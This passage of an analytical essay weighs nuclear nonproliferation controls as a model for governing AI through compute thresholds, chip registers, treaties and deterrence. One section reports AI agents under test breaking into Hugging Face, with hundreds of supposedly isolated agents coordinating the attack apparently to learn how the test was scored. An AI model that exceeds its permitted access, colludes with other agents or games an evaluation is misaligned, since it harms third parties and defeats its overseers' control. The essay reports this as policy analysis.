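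This is a fair answer to anyone who wants scholars to drop the comparison, but it is less help to someone who cites the nuclear record as proof that governments can restrain dangerous actors without mass surveillance. The strength of that precedent depends on how closely today's conditions match those of the nuclear case, whereas a cautionary tale can be useful even if the two technologies have little in common.

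### Conditions that hold at the frontier

AI depends on a scarce physical input, computer chips, at least for now. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think AI and nuclear technology differ more than they resemble each other, but they agree that both depend on finite physical inputs. They estimate that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's compute. AI Frontiers objects that nobody can control chips as tightly as plutonium, because smugglers evade the rules, China may learn to make its own chips, and better algorithms can partly replace hardware. These are good reasons to expect leaks in chip controls, though nuclear controls had leaks as well.

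A more important difference is that each bomb needs its own plutonium, about 8 kilograms, whereas a cluster of chips is free for other work once it finishes training a model, and its owner can copy the model onto other chips. Counting a state's plutonium therefore gives a maximum number of weapons it can have, but counting chips gives no such maximum for copies of a model.

Production is also conspicuous, at least in chip factories and large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that even if simpler chips became dangerous, a secret factory would be easier to find than a secret data centre using its chips. But what people do with the equipment is not conspicuous.

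Few organisations can train the most advanced models, but their leads are short. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor might need a couple of years. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Private ownership makes the group larger and more varied. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models that companies built in 2023 and two that governments built. States already make private nuclear companies accept inspectors, so private ownership need not prevent control, but it gives governments more organisations to supervise.

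### Conditions that are weaker or missing

Klyman and Piliero mainly argue that civil and military uses are easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI. A country can run power reactors without making bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium, and they say neither activity has a peaceful purpose. By contrast, the same AI system might help a chemist find a drug and a terrorist make a neurotoxin. But Klyman and Piliero overstate how clear the nuclear distinction is, since Japan built its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate plutonium for civil fuel.

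The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, argues that governments drew the line between peaceful and military uses through political, legal and technical negotiation, and that the technology itself did not determine it. Most proliferation crises were disputes about where that line lay. Governments adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. India's "peaceful" explosion and the long dispute over Iranian enrichment support her argument.

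But nuclear negotiators had something to measure. In 2015 they could bargain over whether Iran should stop at 3.67 per cent enrichment, and inspectors could check. The nearest equivalent for AI is the number of arithmetic operations used in training (FLOP). Four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Governments could settle on a figure in that range, but it would measure how much computing went into a model, not what the model can do, whereas uranium enriched to 90 per cent has few uses besides weapons and some reactors.

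Nuclear programmes were also slow, which gave other governments time to find them, whereas an AI training run can be very fast. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might make useful work of half of them. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days, and 100,000 would reach 10²⁷ in about seven and a half months. Getting the chips and building a data centre to house them is slower. Monitors would therefore have time to notice a new secret data centre, but much less time to notice a legal one breaking the rules.

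AI most clearly fails the condition that nobody can copy the product. Klyman and Piliero note that once a developer releases a model openly, very little can stop its spread, and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards with further training. According to Hatz, even Girish Sastry and his colleagues, who favour controlling compute, concede that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. The closest equivalent is the weapon design that Khan's network passed around, but his customers still had to make fissile material. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it, usually far fewer than it took to train. Governments and companies can guard weights as they guard plutonium, but they cannot recover them once a copy has leaked.

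Motives also differ, since several states that could have built a bomb did not much want one, while nearly every government and large company wants better AI. According to AI Frontiers, even a single crude bomb transforms a country's position, but the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. If so, there is no obvious point at which a government would be content to stop. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, might be an exception, because a government could fear losing control of it. Scher and colleagues hope this fear will lead governments to agree to a halt, though they acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China felt it strongly enough to do so.

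This may be the most damaging difference, because controls on AI would have to work against governments and companies that want what the controls forbid.

### A threshold that moves

The IAEA can use the same significant quantity every year, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. A skilled designer may be able to build a bomb with less, but physics sets a minimum. For AI, a significant quantity of compute "will always be a moving target" (Kamel 2024, *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*), because better algorithms let developers do more with less.

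If the compute needed for a given capability falls by the same factor every year, the time until a smaller cluster is enough is

years = ln(chips needed now ÷ chips in the smaller cluster) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

The table applies this to a capability that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today, and assumes that training lasts equally long on the smaller cluster.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Years until 10,000 are enough | Until 1,000 | Until 100 | Until 16 |
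|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 11.4 | 17.0 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

A patient developer could get there sooner, because a run that lasts ten times as long needs a tenth of the chips.

Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from earlier research. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give the sixfold rate as their central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put the results of 179 models on 38 tests onto a single scale of capability. To estimate how much capability rises with compute alone, they used three families of Llama models, each built with the same methods at different sizes. They attributed the remaining improvement in leading models to better algorithms and data. Each family has only four models, and the three gave quite different answers, so the estimates range from no fall at all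 to a fiftyfold fall each year.

The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the cluster. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of recent years. At small scales, they could account for an efficiency gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5 times a year, whereas an earlier study had estimated a gain of 22,000-fold, or about 2.5 times a year. Much of the difference came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the older design to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

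That would help monitors, because the threshold would fall more slowly as it approached the size of cluster that is hardest to find. But the experiments used tiny models, with under 30 million parameters, and the results for larger ones are extrapolations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were building ever larger clusters. Under a long-term limit on compute, they might look for methods that suit small runs instead. A treaty restricting compute would impose such a limit, so past progress may be a poor guide to progress under a treaty.

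Progress can also come in jumps, which could remove much of a treaty's margin before anyone noticed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the threefold annual rate.

A capability that gets cheaper does not necessarily become more dangerous, because defenders also benefit from better AI. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may stay much easier to carry out than to stop, and that even where defence eventually wins, there may be a dangerous gap first. Nobody knows how long such a gap would last, so it is hard to say when a falling threshold would matter.

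### When the AI is the danger

Nuclear inspectors guard against people who might divert material, which does nothing until someone uses it, whereas AI systems can now take harmful actions that their operators did not intend. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

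A chip register or a satellite would not have helped here, because the problem was not a hidden data centre. To catch such an attack, monitors would have to track the agents' actions and be able to cut them off. This monitoring need not intrude on the public when a company is testing its own agents on its own machines.

Monitoring becomes more intrusive once a model is in general use. ChatGPT gained 100 million users within months of its release in 2022. To check what a model is doing for its users, a person or a program has to read their requests. That would come much closer to mass surveillance than counting chips does, and it would happen in the largest and best-known data centres. Scher and colleagues want to stop training early partly for this reason. They warn that once a model is dangerous just to run, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, with "more invasive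 measures".

### The case for nuclear-style controls

Baker makes the most careful case that states could verify an AI agreement. He considers only rules on training runs that need thousands of specialised chips, with mechanisms on the chips to help inspectors check compliance. He sees secrecy, cost and the lack of any precedent as the main obstacles, and finds that nuclear negotiators overcame comparable ones. Nearly all states disclose where their nuclear power plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Inspections of civil plants began with research reactors and spread to the rest.

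For Baker's conclusion to hold, engineers would first have to find affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' data, and governments would have to start a limited inspection system that could expand quickly. He also expects states to accept less costly and less intrusive checks for AI than for nuclear weapons, as long as they consider AI a lower priority.

Starting small may be possible, but the easiest checks to introduce are the weakest. Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* and discusses three in detail. She rates a public database of news, patents and shipping records as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She gives voluntary reports by developers a medium rating, and compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre a low one, because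 no international body has the power to demand the lists. Developers could leave anything out of a voluntary report. The compulsory lists are the closest of the three to the accounts that inspectors use for nuclear material.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would go much further. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site. By the same arithmetic, an unmonitored cluster of 16 could pass the lower limit in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach the upper one. The limit on cluster size would therefore help enforce the ban much better than it would the monitoring threshold.

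The treaty would also ban some AI research, and officials would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think the ban is necessary because continued progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. That is fewer than the roughly 100,000 people who hold US Energy Department clearances.

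This is the best argument for the research ban, since watching a small profession could remove the need to watch everyone else. But most cleared nuclear workers accepted the checks as a condition of the job, while AI researchers work for many employers in many countries and have published much of what they know. The number of people with the skills could also grow. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the controls, though they think uncontrolled superintelligence would concentrate power far more. Their treaty is an awkward example of restraint without mass surveillance, because they list America's existing surveillance, including of its own citizens, among the precedents for verification.

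In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that would not depend on a treaty. As Hatz describes it, they adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on its critical AI infrastructure might deter a power from trying to dominate its rivals with superintelligence. The idea suits large data centres, which are visible, expensive and dependent on outside power. Rivals have strong reasons to look for them and would not need inspectors on the ground or monitoring of the public.

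Attacks on nuclear sites, however, have made nuclear programmes harder to monitor. After Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq moved its effort into secret plants, and inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the strikes of 2025. A government that expected attacks on its data centres would have a strong reason to divide them into smaller, hidden ones. Bombing a data centre would also fail to destroy a model if a copy of the weights existed elsewhere. Sabotage might still deter a project that needs one enormous site, but it would become a weaker deterrent as the hardware requirement fell.

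### What the critics would do instead

Critics of the nuclear model mostly want to regulate how people use AI. Chatham House suggested in 2023 that regulators approve AI products in stages, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, and that an international panel gather evidence on the risks. It also said there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face makes such a risk harder to dismiss as pure speculation, though the attack was nowhere near a catastrophe. AI Frontiers would rely on existing bodies that set standards for fields such as aviation and telecommunications, and argues that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical measures.

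Klyman and Piliero argue that governments can agree on how to behave even when they cannot contain a technology. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged not to use hacking to steal intellectual property, although both countries kept the ability to do so. The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement governs how warships behave near each other without limiting which ships each navy may own. A similar agreement on AI could require countries to warn each other about dangerous incidents or the start of large training runs. Governments could also accept responsibility for what their companies do, as they have for activities in space.

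These ideas suit governments and companies that have a reputation to protect and expect to deal with each other again. They are much less convincing as a way to restrain the people Bostrom worries about, who would use a destructive technology whatever the penalty. The critics show that the nuclear model fits AI badly in several ways, but they don't show that their own proposals would restrain those people.

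### From sites to people

Whether hardware controls can stay focused on sites depends on how much hardware a dangerous project needs. The world's stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents could form at most about 2,000 clusters of 10,000, not far above the number of places the IAEA already covers. The same chips could form about 20,000 clusters of 1,000, 200,000 clusters of 100, or 1.3 million clusters of 16. Most chips will never be divided so finely, but a monitor would have to consider the possibility.

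Satellites become unreliable for detecting clusters of fewer than about 10,000 chips, so monitors would depend more on tracking each chip after it leaves the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this tracking does not fail at any particular cluster size. A chip register would list objects and their owners, as car registers do, so governments would not have to shift controls from chips to people as soon as clusters become too small for satellites to detect reliably. The register would have trouble covering smuggled chips and chips sold before it began.

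Investigators would probably have to switch from targeted to broad searches if the computing power needed for dangerous AI fell to somewhere between 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. At 2025 prices, 1,000 chips would cost about $30 million, so there would be few private buyers, and investigators could start with the purchase. A hundred would cost about $3 million, which a great many businesses and laboratories could afford. To find a missing hundred, investigators might have to search the payments, cloud accounts and electricity records of all of them. If consumer computers became enough, the search would reach households, and it would be hard to call that anything but mass surveillance.

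In the table, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take only 100 in about four years at the sixfold rate, six years at the threefold rate, and 17 years at the slowest. That range is too wide for a government to plan around a date. A government could delay the change by registering chips early, while large clusters still matter most, or by restricting research, which means watching researchers.

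Models that anyone can download are already past this point, because the people who run them need little hardware and can remain anonymous. Governments could still guard whatever a misuser would need next. Someone who used a model to design a pathogen would also need biological materials and somewhere to work with them, which officials could monitor much as they monitor nuclear sites. This is close to what AI Frontiers recommends, and it works when the harm requires something else that governments can control, but a cyberattack may need only a computer and an internet connection.
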